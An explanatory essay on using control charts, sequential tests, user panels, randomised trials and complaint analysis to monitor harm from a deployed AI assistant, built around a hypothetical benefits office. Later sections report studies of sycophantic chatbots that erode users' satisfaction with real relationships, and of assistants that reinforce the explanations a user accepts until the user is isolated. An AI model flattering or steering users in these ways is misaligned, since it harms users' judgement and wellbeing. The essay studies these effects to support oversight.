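A Shewhart chart can detect a change nearly as fast as the CUSUM if it is set to raise a false alarm about every eleven weeks. Researchers often design charts to average 200 or 370 points between false alarms, but Zwetsloot and colleagues argue that this number should depend on the consequences of false and missed alarms. If a caseworker can check an alarm in one afternoon, the office can accept several false alarms a year to prevent three days of losses. Several a year is probably too many if every alarm means taking the assistant offline.

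The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is another way of pooling several days:

**Z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)Z_{t−1}**

With λ = 0.1, today's count has a weight of 10%, yesterday's has 9% and the count from two days ago has 8.1%. Averaging reduces the standard deviation from 4.45 to about 1.0, so a lasting rise of four harmful conversations a day eventually stands out. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe the EWMA as easier to understand than the CUSUM but ad hoc, whereas the CUSUM has some optimal properties for the size of change it is designed to detect.

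The Shewhart chart is still useful for short faults. If a broken data feed caused 40 harmful conversations in one day's sample, the Shewhart chart would signal that evening, but a CUSUM starting from zero would reach only 18.1. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore support running a Shewhart chart alongside a CUSUM or an EWMA.

All these figures apply only if the office knows that the normal count is 20. If it estimates the count from 30 days of data, it will get 19 or less by chance about one time in nine. A CUSUM built around 19 would give a false alarm roughly every three months instead of every thirteen. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that getting close to textbook performance generally takes an impractically large baseline sample. A deployer should treat published run lengths as rough guides and start collecting its baseline well before it needs one.

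### When the mix of cases changes

The harm rate can rise even if the assistant answers every type of question as well as before. In the earlier example, housing questions made up 10% of conversations and went wrong 6% of the time, while the rest went wrong about 0.44% of the time. If a round of rent increases pushed the housing share to 13.6%, the overall rate would rise from about 1% to 1.2%.

Surgeons have a similar problem, since one who accepts sicker patients will probably have more deaths. In 2000, Steiner and colleagues developed a CUSUM that takes each patient's risk into account. Instead of comparing a daily count with a fixed k, it gives each case a score. Let p be the expected risk for that type of conversation and R the rise in the odds of harm that the office wants to detect:

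- A harmful conversation adds ln(R) − ln(1 − p + Rp).
- A harmless conversation subtracts ln(1 − p + Rp).

With R = 1.2, a harmless housing conversation subtracts 0.012 from the sum, about thirteen times as much as a harmless conversation on any other topic. A week with more housing questions produces more harmful conversations but also larger deductions, so the sum doesn't climb merely because the mix has changed.

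When the housing share goes up, 2,000 more people a week get harmful advice, but a risk-adjusted chart is designed not to signal that increase. The claimants' losses are real whatever caused them, so the office needs an unadjusted chart to track harm to claimants as well as an adjusted one to track the assistant's performance.

Risk adjustment also depends on accurate risk estimates. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) extends Steiner's method to check whether the estimates are calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, harm occurs in 6% of the cases given a 6% risk. The paper's CUSUM compares how well the outcomes so far fit the forecasts as given with how well they fit a specified error in the forecasts, such as being uniformly too low or too extreme. It recalculates its limits by simulation at each step, which keeps the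 false-alarm rate steady as the mix of cases varies.

Franck and colleagues tried the chart on an image classifier that estimated the probability that a picture showed a vehicle rather than an animal. They trained and calibrated the classifier without any pictures of planes or birds. The chart gave no signal during 8,000 images of familiar types, then signalled a change 47 images after planes and birds began to appear.

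That was an easy test, because every image after the switch was of an unfamiliar type. In practice, new kinds of case would probably arrive mixed with old ones, and detection would be slower. On the same data, charts designed to detect forecasts that were too high, or not extreme enough, missed the change, so an office that doesn't know how its forecasts will fail would have to run several charts.

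### When predictions change the outcome

Suppose the office uses its risk forecasts to decide which claimants a caseworker should phone. If the calls work, many high-risk claimants never lose any money, and the forecasts look too high even though they were right.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, simulated this problem for a hospital algorithm that predicts whether a patient will need to return within 30 days. Clinicians who trust it arrange follow-up appointments for high-risk patients, which may keep them out of hospital. The simulation compared three things that a CUSUM could check:

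- whether the algorithm's high-risk and low-risk labels were accurate enough on average;
- whether they were accurate enough within each listed subgroup of patients;
- whether the predicted probabilities were overconfident (closer to 0 or 1 than the true risk) in any subgroup.

Each check could use either ordinary hospital records or records from patients whom the hospital had partly randomised to follow-up, which made six procedures. The researchers compared these with a naive CUSUM, which ignored the effect of treatment. They introduced a change after 500 patients and tested twelve versions of it, varying its size, the subgroup it affected and whether it applied to patients with or without follow-up.

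The naive chart was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, partly because treatment had already made the algorithm look less accurate, but it was among the slowest in other versions. Of the procedures that allowed for treatment, checking for overconfidence consistently detected changes best, particularly small changes and those that affected fewer patients. However, an alarm from this check may only mean that the algorithm was badly calibrated from the start.

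Randomised records helped when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed detection when it affected patients without it. Ordinary records contained more patients without follow-up because clinicians left more patients without it in ordinary practice. Feng and colleagues conclude that ordinary records with the overconfidence check would be reasonable here. This approach relies on the records containing everything that influenced both the clinician's decision and the patient's outcome, which a hospital cannot verify. A benefits office would have the same difficulty if caseworkers chose whom to phone partly on a hunch.

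### Looking at the data repeatedly

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the office runs it. If the office tests each week's audit separately against a known baseline, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Tests on overlapping data have a similar problem. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a team that checks a language-model grader against human labels. The team reran a standard test on a rolling window after every new result. The test gave a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

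A control chart will give some false alarms, and its designer chooses how often. A sequential test instead limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. Vaccine safety researchers often use one called MaxSPRT, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues explain in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) that the US Food and Drug Administration often uses it to check for side effects as data arrive.

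At each look, the analyst compares the number of harmful events so far, O, with the number expected if nothing is wrong, E. If O is larger, the strength of the evidence is:

**log-likelihood ratio = O × ln(O / E) − (O − E)**

The analyst sets the threshold before monitoring starts by simulating the whole programme many times, assuming no real effect, and recording the highest ratio each simulation reaches at any look. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the simulations exceed.

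A week after the update, the office would expect to have found 168 harmful conversations, compared with a baseline of 140. The ratio would be 168 × ln(1.2) − 28 = 2.6. If the office had planned only this one test, the threshold would be about 1.35 and it could declare a rise. With daily tests for a year, the threshold is above 3, so the office would have to wait for more data.

MaxSPRT suits a change with a known date, such as a vaccine launch or a software update. Ten days after the update, the ratio should be about 3.8 if monitoring started on the day of the update, but only about 0.4 if it started 100 days earlier, because the long normal period dilutes the evidence. A CUSUM is better for changes that could begin at any time, because it keeps returning to zero while the rate is normal.

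Correcting for repeated looks does not correct for an unfair comparison. To measure both problems, Schuemie and colleagues used American health records from the 2009–10 H1N1 flu vaccination campaign. They chose 93 outcomes that the vaccine almost certainly doesn't cause, such as a bruised toe, so that any signal would be false. They then looked at the data monthly for nine months, aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. One analysis compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year:

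| Correction | Share of harmless outcomes that signalled |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| MaxSPRT | 18.3% |
| Adjustment for bias | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

The adjustment for bias used the spread of results for the other harmless outcomes to estimate how misleading the comparison tended to be. It helped more than MaxSPRT. A second analysis, which compared people with themselves at other times, had a false-alarm rate of only 4.3% without any correction. For the benefits office, last year's claimants could easily be a poor comparison group for this year's, and handling repeated looks at the data carefully would not fix that.

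### Cycles, clusters and hundreds of charts

Ordinary charts assume that each day's count varies independently around the same average. Usage of a public service seldom behaves so neatly.

Suppose the harm rate is 0.9% on weekdays and 1.25% at weekends, when people with more complicated circumstances have time to ask. The average is still 1.0%, but the expected count on each weekend day is 25, and the Shewhart chart gives a false alarm about every ten weeks instead of every 56. The office can set a separate baseline for each day of the week. It could also chart weekly totals, but then the chart could not signal until the end of the week, and Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that combining too much data loses information.

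Correlated data cause false alarms too. Suppose the office samples claimants instead of conversations, and each harmed claimant asks the same question twice and gets the same wrong answer. Harmful conversations then arrive in pairs, which makes the daily count more variable. With the average still at 20, the chance of reaching 34 rises from about 0.3% to 2.7%, or about one false alarm every 37 days. Counting each claimant once would fix the problem here. When one day's count helps to predict the next, the usual remedy is to predict each day's count with a model and chart the prediction errors.

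Many deployers will want separate charts for each topic, language and group of users. If each of 300 charts gives a false alarm once every 390 days, a deployer will get about five false alarms a week. To bring the total back to about one a year, it would have to raise every chart's limit so far that a CUSUM with 2,000 graded conversations a day would take about 25 days to detect the rise to 1.2%, instead of 10. Few groups would have that many graded conversations a day.

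A single overall chart can miss a fault in one topic, because the fault may barely move the total. Li simulated a mild drop in quality that affected a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, whether a stronger language model graded 10%, 20% or 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic did detect it at the same grading rates. A sensible compromise is one overall chart, a few charts for groups where harm would be worst, and an agreed order for investigating signals.

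### When the grader or the baseline changes

Changes in the grader also affect a chart of graded conversations, and can look like a rise in harm or hide a real one.

Li tested a safeguard in which the current grader regularly rescored 200 old items with fixed human labels. The product can't affect those items, so a change in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, a carefully calibrated CUSUM-type detector detected the change in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other. A newer kind of sequential test, which stays valid however often people check the results, detected it in 97% and 83%. So the CUSUM isn't always the best choice, though these were short streams with about 180 rescored items after each change.

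Updating the baseline too often can hide a slow rise in the harm rate. Suppose the rate climbs by 0.02 percentage points a month, from 1.0% to 1.24% over a year. If the office resets its baseline each month to the previous month's rate, it has to detect a difference of only 0.4 harmful conversations a day, which it has almost no chance of doing. By the end of the year, the assistant is harming 2,400 more people a week than at the start. With the baseline fixed at 20 harmful conversations a day, the CUSUM would probably signal within five months.

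The choice of baseline depends partly on the field. Quality control and machine learning use almost the same method, the CUSUM, which machine-learning researchers usually call the "Page–Hinkley test". Franck and colleagues point out that quality-control engineers take the baseline from a target or initial data, while machine-learning researchers most often use the average of all the data so far, including the newest. A deployer that installs standard drift-detection software may therefore get a moving baseline without choosing one.

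Still, the office can't keep the same baseline for ever. If engineers fix some errors and the rate falls to 0.8%, a rise back to 1.0% would go unnoticed against the old baseline. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) also cites work suggesting that fixed baselines may not suit systems that continue to learn after release. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) describes comparing a model's behaviour with both the previous period and the original baseline. The office could make both comparisons, using the first to detect a sudden jump and the second to detect a slow climb. It should lower the baseline after a confirmed improvement, but raise it only if someone has decided that the higher rate is acceptable.

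### Tests on language models

Little evidence yet shows how well control charts detect rising harm from language models in real use. Xie makes a good case for treating deployed models as a process to monitor, but the paper includes no experiments. Published tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly use simulated changes or measure something other than a harm rate across users.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a CUSUM within a single answer to find where the model starts making things up. Among the cases it caught, the CUSUM signalled within 11 to 13 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 31 for a simpler method. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests whether a provider has altered the model behind a service. Detecting a change could warn a deployer to look more closely, but it wouldn't show whether the new version does more harm.

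The most thorough test of standard charts is *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026). Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, tracked things like budgets and warehouse stock over 100-turn conversations. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Şenol applied five detectors, including CUSUM and EWMA, to measures of each answer's quality, but none gave a reliable early warning across models.

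The detectors' measurements were part of the problem. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, its answers stayed nearly as coherent, and repeated answers to the same question became more alike. Şenol suggests that a model with a wrong running total can reason coherently and repeatedly from it, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause of the collapse. A deployer that charts how fluent or consistent the benefits assistant sounds could miss a serious rise in wrong advice.

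The other problem was the amount of data needed. In simulations, a single conversation could reliably reveal only a fall in accuracy of about 50 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduced this to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. These results are a reason to monitor across many users, as the benefits office does, but 10 points is still fifty times the change the office is looking for. The models were also much weaker than the best available in 2026, and the tasks had exact answers, unlike much real advice.

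### A steady rate can still be too high

A control chart can show that the harm rate has changed, but not whether the rate is acceptable. If the assistant had harmed people in 1.0% of conversations since its launch, the office would have built that rate into the baseline. The chart would then give only false alarms, even with losses of $150,000 a week. A constant rate of 5% would also produce only false alarms.

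In Şenol's experiment, an extreme case, accuracy fell from the first turn even in the conversations meant to supply a normal baseline. As a result, in most configurations no alarm limit for accuracy could keep false alarms to the 5% target.

To judge the level, the office must compare it with a standard that doesn't come from the assistant's own past. It can do this with the CUSUM by basing k on that standard. If the office decided that no more than 0.5% of conversations should be harmful, it would expect at most 10 a day in its sample and could set k at about 11. With the assistant still at 1.0%, S would rise by about 9 a day and pass a limit of 22 on roughly the third day, even though the harm rate hadn't changed.

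*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests a more elaborate version on a small question-answering model. The method combines a few human labels with another model's predictions, and raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the error rate is above an allowed level. The researchers gradually added questions that the model couldn't answer, and the true error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a method without the predictions. Waiting for strong evidence delayed the alarm by more than 200 steps, while the error rate was already above the limit.

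A control chart can detect real changes that are too small to matter much. If an accurate, stable grader checked all of the assistant's roughly 143,000 conversations a day, a well-tuned CUSUM could detect a rise from 1.00% to 1.02% in about two weeks. That rise would cost claimants about $3,000 a week in total, and finding its cause might cost the office more. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes are large enough to matter and making the chart less sensitive to smaller ones, which for a CUSUM means raising k.

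## Following the same users over time

A harm rate of 1.0% could mean that a different 10,000 claimants lose $15 each week, or that the same 10,000 lose $15 every week, which adds up to $780 each over a year. The benefits office's audits and control charts would look the same in both cases because they count conversations. To tell the two apart, the office has to sample people and follow them over time.

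### What changes when the unit is a person

Suppose the assistant's million weekly conversations come from 500,000 claimants, of whom 450,000 have one conversation each and 50,000 have eleven each. The heavy users are 10% of claimants but account for 55% of conversations, so a random sample of conversations will be mostly theirs. Such a sample works for counting wrong answers but misrepresents the typical claimant's experience. If 1.6% of the light users' conversations go wrong and 0.5% of the heavy users' do, the audit will find a rate of about 1.0%, although 90% of claimants face a rate of 1.6%.

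A random sample of claimants, by contrast, contains few heavy users, and some harms may fall mostly on them. The office can add more heavy users to the sample and reweight the results, as it did with housing questions.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's voice mode with people who had been among voice mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Automated classifiers looked for emotional cues, such as users seeking support or ChatGPT calling them by pet names. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. This suggests that any harm from emotional use would be concentrated in a few people, though the cues are not harms in themselves.

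Clustering determines how many people a given rate affects. In the Claude study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion. If each conversation carries the same independent risk, the chance that someone with 500 conversations a year has at least one of these is:

**1 − (1 − 1/1,300)⁵⁰⁰ = 32%**

A million such users would have about 385,000 severe conversations a year between them. The number of people affected depends on how the risk is spread:

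| Who is at risk | Users with at least one severe conversation | Average number for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 319,000 | 1.2 |
| Only 10% of users | 98,000 | 3.9 |
| Only 1% of users | 10,000 | 38 |

Someone whose chatbot distorts reality 38 times a year is probably in much more trouble than someone who has one such conversation, but an audit of single conversations would give the same rate whether these conversations were concentrated among a few users or spread across many.

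A grader's mistakes add up when the measure is whether a user has ever had a flagged conversation. If a grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, about 39% of users with 500 such conversations will have at least one false flag. It is safer to count each user's flags and have human reviewers check users with several.

Clustering also makes a sample less informative, because a second conversation with the same claimant partly repeats what the first one showed. The design effect measures this loss:

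**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Here *m* is the number of conversations sampled from each user, and ρ is the within-user correlation. It is 0 if one harmful conversation doesn't change the chance that the same user's other conversations are harmful, and 1 if each user's conversations are either all harmful or all harmless. With a harm rate of 1.0% and a correlation of 0.2, if one of a claimant's conversations is harmful, each of her others has about a 21% chance of being harmful.

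If the office reads five conversations from each of 2,800 claimants, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 14,000 conversations then provide only as much information as 14,000 / 1.8, or about 7,800, independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 0.165 to 0.22 percentage points. Reading one conversation from each of 14,000 claimants would avoid this loss of precision, but the office could not see patterns within a person's use.

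The same correlation helps the office measure a change. If it reads one conversation from each claimant before the update and one after, stable differences between people partly cancel out. Detecting the rise from 1.0% to 1.2% then takes about 34,000 conversations in each period, instead of 42,600 unrelated ones.

### Patterns that no single conversation shows

Imagine a claimant who asks the assistant eight questions over a year, about deadlines, forms and her rent. Her messages suggest she qualifies for a heating allowance, but she never asks about it and the assistant never mentions it. Every reply is correct and answers her question, so a grader who reads the conversations one at a time marks all eight as harmless. A grader who read them together might notice she had missed a year of payments.

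Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts in the Claude study, although they argue that repeated disempowerment compounds. Someone who acts on a distorted belief may end up in a situation that reflects the distortion, and then ask for more advice about that situation. Their rates can't measure how often this happens.

A deployer can recruit a panel, a random sample of users whom it follows for months. It should keep following people who stop using the system, because those who left after bad advice are some of the most important to hear from. It should also add new members regularly, since a panel recruited in January contains nobody who arrived in June. Accounts are an imperfect substitute for people, because a family may share one account and one person may have several.

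The least intrusive method is to keep labels instead of conversations. Phang and colleagues linked each classifier's result to an internal user identifier, but nobody read the conversations or stored them for the study. They then fitted a straight line to each heavy user's daily share of flagged conversations over three months. The line was flat or falling for most users and rising for a small group. Some of the falls may be a return to normal, because people first counted as heavy users on an unusually heavy day. Phang and colleagues also could not tell whether the rises came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from events in users' lives.

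Grading whole chat histories reveals more, but it requires consent. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, could donate their chat logs. A browser extension let participants export their history and remove sensitive passages before uploading it, according to the supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026).

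Compared with the other people surveyed, the 237 donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more to them and reported lower well-being. (The supplement is inconsistent about whether donors used the site more or less intensively.) The researchers corrected for these differences with a model of who chose to donate, but such a model can adjust only for the differences it includes. A deployer that asks users for their histories should expect a similar problem and compare donors with its other users before generalising from them.

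Linking conversations to later outcomes avoids relying on a grader's judgment or a user's memory. The benefits office could check whether a claimant's payment was corrected or whether she won an appeal. A billing assistant's deployer could look for corrected bills. These records also cover people who have stopped using the assistant.

Outcome records have limits too. A claimant who doesn't know she was underpaid won't appeal, so the office would miss her unless it also reviewed a random sample of claims. Corrections can take months, so they are too slow for a daily chart. People who never used the assistant also have their claims corrected, and comparing them with users is risky because people with complicated claims may be more likely to ask for help.

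### Dropout and faulty memory

A panel will understate how common a harm is if the people harmed drop out at a higher rate than everyone else. Suppose an assistant repeatedly harms 100 of the 1,000 people in a panel. If half of those 100 drop out, along with a fifth of the other 900, 50 harmed people remain among 770, and the measured share falls from 10% to 6.5%.

Long studies can lose many of their participants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using the site. Analysing only current users would have excluded these 108 as well, and skewed the sample towards people who had used the site more intensively at the start, because less intensive users were more likely to stop.

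Surveys also depend on memory. People forget minor events, so questions usually cover a short period, such as the past week. People also misremember when events happened, so someone may still include an upsetting event from ten days ago.

Converting a weekly figure into a yearly one requires following individuals. If 13% of people have a bad experience each week, the share who have at least one in a year could be 13%, if the same people are affected every week, or more than 99%, if the risk is independent from week to week.

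### What Instagram's users said

That 13% comes from a real survey. Arturo Béjar was responsible for Facebook's efforts to keep users safe from 2009 to 2015 (Bejar, 2023, *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*), and later worked as a consultant for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Record reports that his team created a recurring questionnaire, Bad Emotional Experience Feedback, which asked Instagram users about the previous seven days. He made some of the results public in November 2023.

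Fortune (2023) reports that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram that week. The Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles* reports that 26% of users under 16 recalled a bad experience from seeing hostility towards someone because of race, religion or identity, and more than a fifth felt terrible about themselves after viewing other people's posts.

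Béjar told the Senate that Meta defined harm too narrowly and was "grading its own homework". A content measure like Pinterest's, which counts only views of rule-breaking posts, can be very low even when many users have bad experiences. If 0.05% of views are of rule-breaking posts and a teenager sees 1,000 posts a week, she has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one rule-breaking post that week. Many bad experiences also involve no broken rule. For example, a friend's holiday photos, which no content filter should remove, can make a teenager feel terrible about herself.

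The survey isn't a perfect measure of harm either. Upset users may be more likely to respond, and people differ in what they count as an unwanted advance. The survey also doesn't show how many of these teenagers would have had similar experiences elsewhere. But when the results of a survey and a content measure differ this much, the company should check whether its definition of harm leaves out what troubles its users.

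Surveys are best suited to harms that people feel. The maker of a companion app could learn a lot by asking users each month how lonely they are. The benefits office would learn less by asking claimants whether they had received wrong advice, because most of those who lost $15 never noticed.

### What randomised trials have found

Even with a perfect panel, it is hard to show that an AI system caused a change in its users. Chatbots may make people lonelier, but people may also use chatbots because they are already lonely. Randomised trials separate these explanations by assigning participants to different chatbots at random.

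*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a text version, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to daily conversations that were personal, practical or on any subject. They measured loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

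In the updated results, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse, but this could be because people who were already struggling used it more.

Phang and colleagues' earlier summary of the trial was more favourable to the voice versions, which it linked to less loneliness, dependence and problematic use. That analysis adjusted for how long people had used ChatGPT, which can distort a randomised comparison because the version people receive may affect how long they use it.

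The trial could easily have missed a small effect. About 327 people finished with each version. With groups of that size, and without adjusting for people's starting scores, a trial has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using ChatGPT at all had helped or harmed people. Smaller trials can miss even larger effects. The trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants, and two equal groups from a sample that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

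A larger British trial varied how much a chatbot tried to build a relationship with its user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 adults to five versions of the model Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal to very warm. They made the versions with a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activations that they could turn up or down. Participants talked to their version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

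In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder when their conversations ended, especially with the warmer versions. Ratings from a single session would have exaggerated the warmer versions' appeal and missed people's growing attachment.

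Kirk and colleagues also checked these feelings against behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. About 44% did so, and they had reported much more sadness about parting than those who skipped it.

After a month, average emotional health did not differ measurably between people who used the warmer and colder versions (95% interval for the difference: −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations). That rules out a large average effect over four weeks, but an effect at the edge of the interval could still matter for a product with many users. If 100 million people's scores followed a bell curve and all fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about 280,000 more people would score more than two standard deviations below the original average.

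The average may also hide differences between people. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether they came to like the chatbot more or less, and whether they became more or less sad to part from it. In 23% of cases, liking fell while sadness at parting rose, which they treat as a possible sign of dependency. That percentage means little on its own, because everyone had to go into one of four groups and even slight changes counted. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative because participants were randomly assigned to them. The pattern was about 4.3 percentage points more common with a warmer version than with a colder one, or one extra person for every 23 who used the warmer version.

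In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested excessive agreement instead of warmth. In their three-week trial, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o or had no AI conversations. In the chatbot groups, 84.3% of participants completed all 12 sessions. The researchers allowed for missing answers in their analysis, but assumed that the recorded answers could account for any difference between people who left and people who stayed.

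After three weeks, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, so about 58% of the neutral group would score above the average person in the sycophantic group. The sycophantic group was also 0.19 standard deviations more inclined to seek advice from its chatbot relative to friends and family. Its members didn't spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them.

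These effects are small, and satisfaction was one of the trial's exploratory measures. The researchers also chose topics where agreement was likely to be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects might be smaller in everyday use. But the trial illustrates a kind of harm that grading single conversations would miss. Participants found the sycophantic conversations more helpful than the neutral ones and felt better after them, so a deployer that relied on ratings after each chat would have concluded that sycophancy was good for its users.

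### Longer studies without random assignment

Three or four weeks may be too short for a slow harm to appear. Two studies followed people for a year, but neither controlled who used chatbots.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They surveyed participants four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a significant loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

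In the year-long Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues found that people who used the site more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and that this continued use was associated with very slightly lower well-being. A person one standard deviation above average in initial use had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower by way of continued use. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of the association. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being together, so it can't show which came first. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have become unhappy and turned to a chatbot as a result.

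Together, the trials and surveys suggest that a few weeks of ordinary chatbot use is unlikely to cause a large average harm to mental health. They don't rule out a small harm that builds over years, or a serious one limited to a few people. Finding either would take bigger panels than any of these studies had, and providers are best placed to recruit them.

### The trajectory-neglect argument

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026), Li, Jiang and Liu gave the name "trajectory neglect" to underestimating harms that depend on a history of AI use. They argue that this happens when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents.

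One example is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation, so a reviewer could approve every one. Over many sessions, though, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps returning to them, until the user finds it harder to consider others.

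Li and colleagues give three reasons why people overlook such harms. First, a gradual loss of independent judgement, unlike a dangerous answer, leaves no single document to copy and inspect. Second, the cause of such harms is hard to establish, because an assistant may contribute to someone's isolation, respond to it, or both. Third, measuring them requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a length of time, whereas a test of outputs can be repeated in an afternoon.

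Li and colleagues are right that a sample of acceptable replies doesn't show that a system is safe to use every day for a year. But their position paper has no new data, so it doesn't establish how much harm people are overlooking. They present their example as a possibility to investigate, not as something they observed.

They also say that repeated use is not itself harm. People may return to an assistant because it helps them learn or makes them less lonely, and useful advice is supposed to change what people think and do. A deployer therefore has to name a specific bad outcome and show that using the system makes it more likely. If the benefits office flagged everyone who had more than 20 conversations, it would mostly find people with complicated claims.

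Effects can also differ between users. Li and colleagues cite research on teenagers in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little change for the rest. An average near zero could hide all three. Looking for an affected group after collecting the data is risky because a researcher who tests enough groups will find a difference by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues named in advance several groups that might be more affected by sycophancy, including people with weak social ties and people with high trust in AI, and found no sign that they were.

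The main objection to following the same users over time is that the cost could delay useful products. Li and colleagues reply that the evidence required should depend on the role a system plays. A tool that answers one question about a deadline needs much less study than a companion that remembers its user and talks to her every evening.

Privacy is a harder problem, because detecting a pattern can require intimate records that a deployer shouldn't keep. Li and colleagues recommend consent, limited retention and collecting as little data as possible. The benefits office could follow a few thousand volunteers, store labels instead of most transcripts, and delete the link between each volunteer and her data when she leaves the panel. But it would then know little about everyone else, and people who distrust the office would probably be the least likely to volunteer.

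## Pooling weak complaints to find harmed groups

The benefits office's 20 or so complaints a week are each too minor to act on, and their total is a poor measure of how much harm the assistant does. But the office knows what each complaint is about and often who sent it. If one topic or group accounts for more of the complaints than expected, the complaints together can be evidence of a fault.

### Comparing complaints with one another

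Drug regulators have a similar problem, because doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily and leave most cases out. Regulators therefore use disproportionality analysis, which compares how often people report a side effect for one drug with how often they report it for others. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give the standard formulas, which start from a table like this one (the numbers are invented):

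| Reports about | Liver injury | Other side effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injury makes up 3% of the reports about drug X but only 1% of those about other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

**PRR = (12 / 400) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 3**

Under one common rule, analysts look more closely if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-square statistic is at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected by chance, and here it is about 14.

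This comparison can still work when most cases go unreported. If people report one in twenty cases for every drug and side effect, all four counts shrink by the same factor and the PRR is still 3.

A deployer can use the same table, replacing drugs with versions of its system and side effects with complaint topics. Suppose the 2,000 extra harmful conversations a week are all about appeal deadlines, which previously accounted for 100 of the 10,000. At one complaint per 500 harmful conversations, total complaints rise from 20 to 24 a week, which looks like chance. But complaints about deadlines rise from one every five weeks to about four a week, or from 1% to 17.5% of the total. A caseworker who sorted complaints by topic would probably notice within two weeks.

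### A signal, but not a rate

The PRR doesn't show how many of drug X's users had a liver injury. Like AI incident databases, drug reports provide no denominator. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains that drug reports leave out people who took the drug and had no problem.

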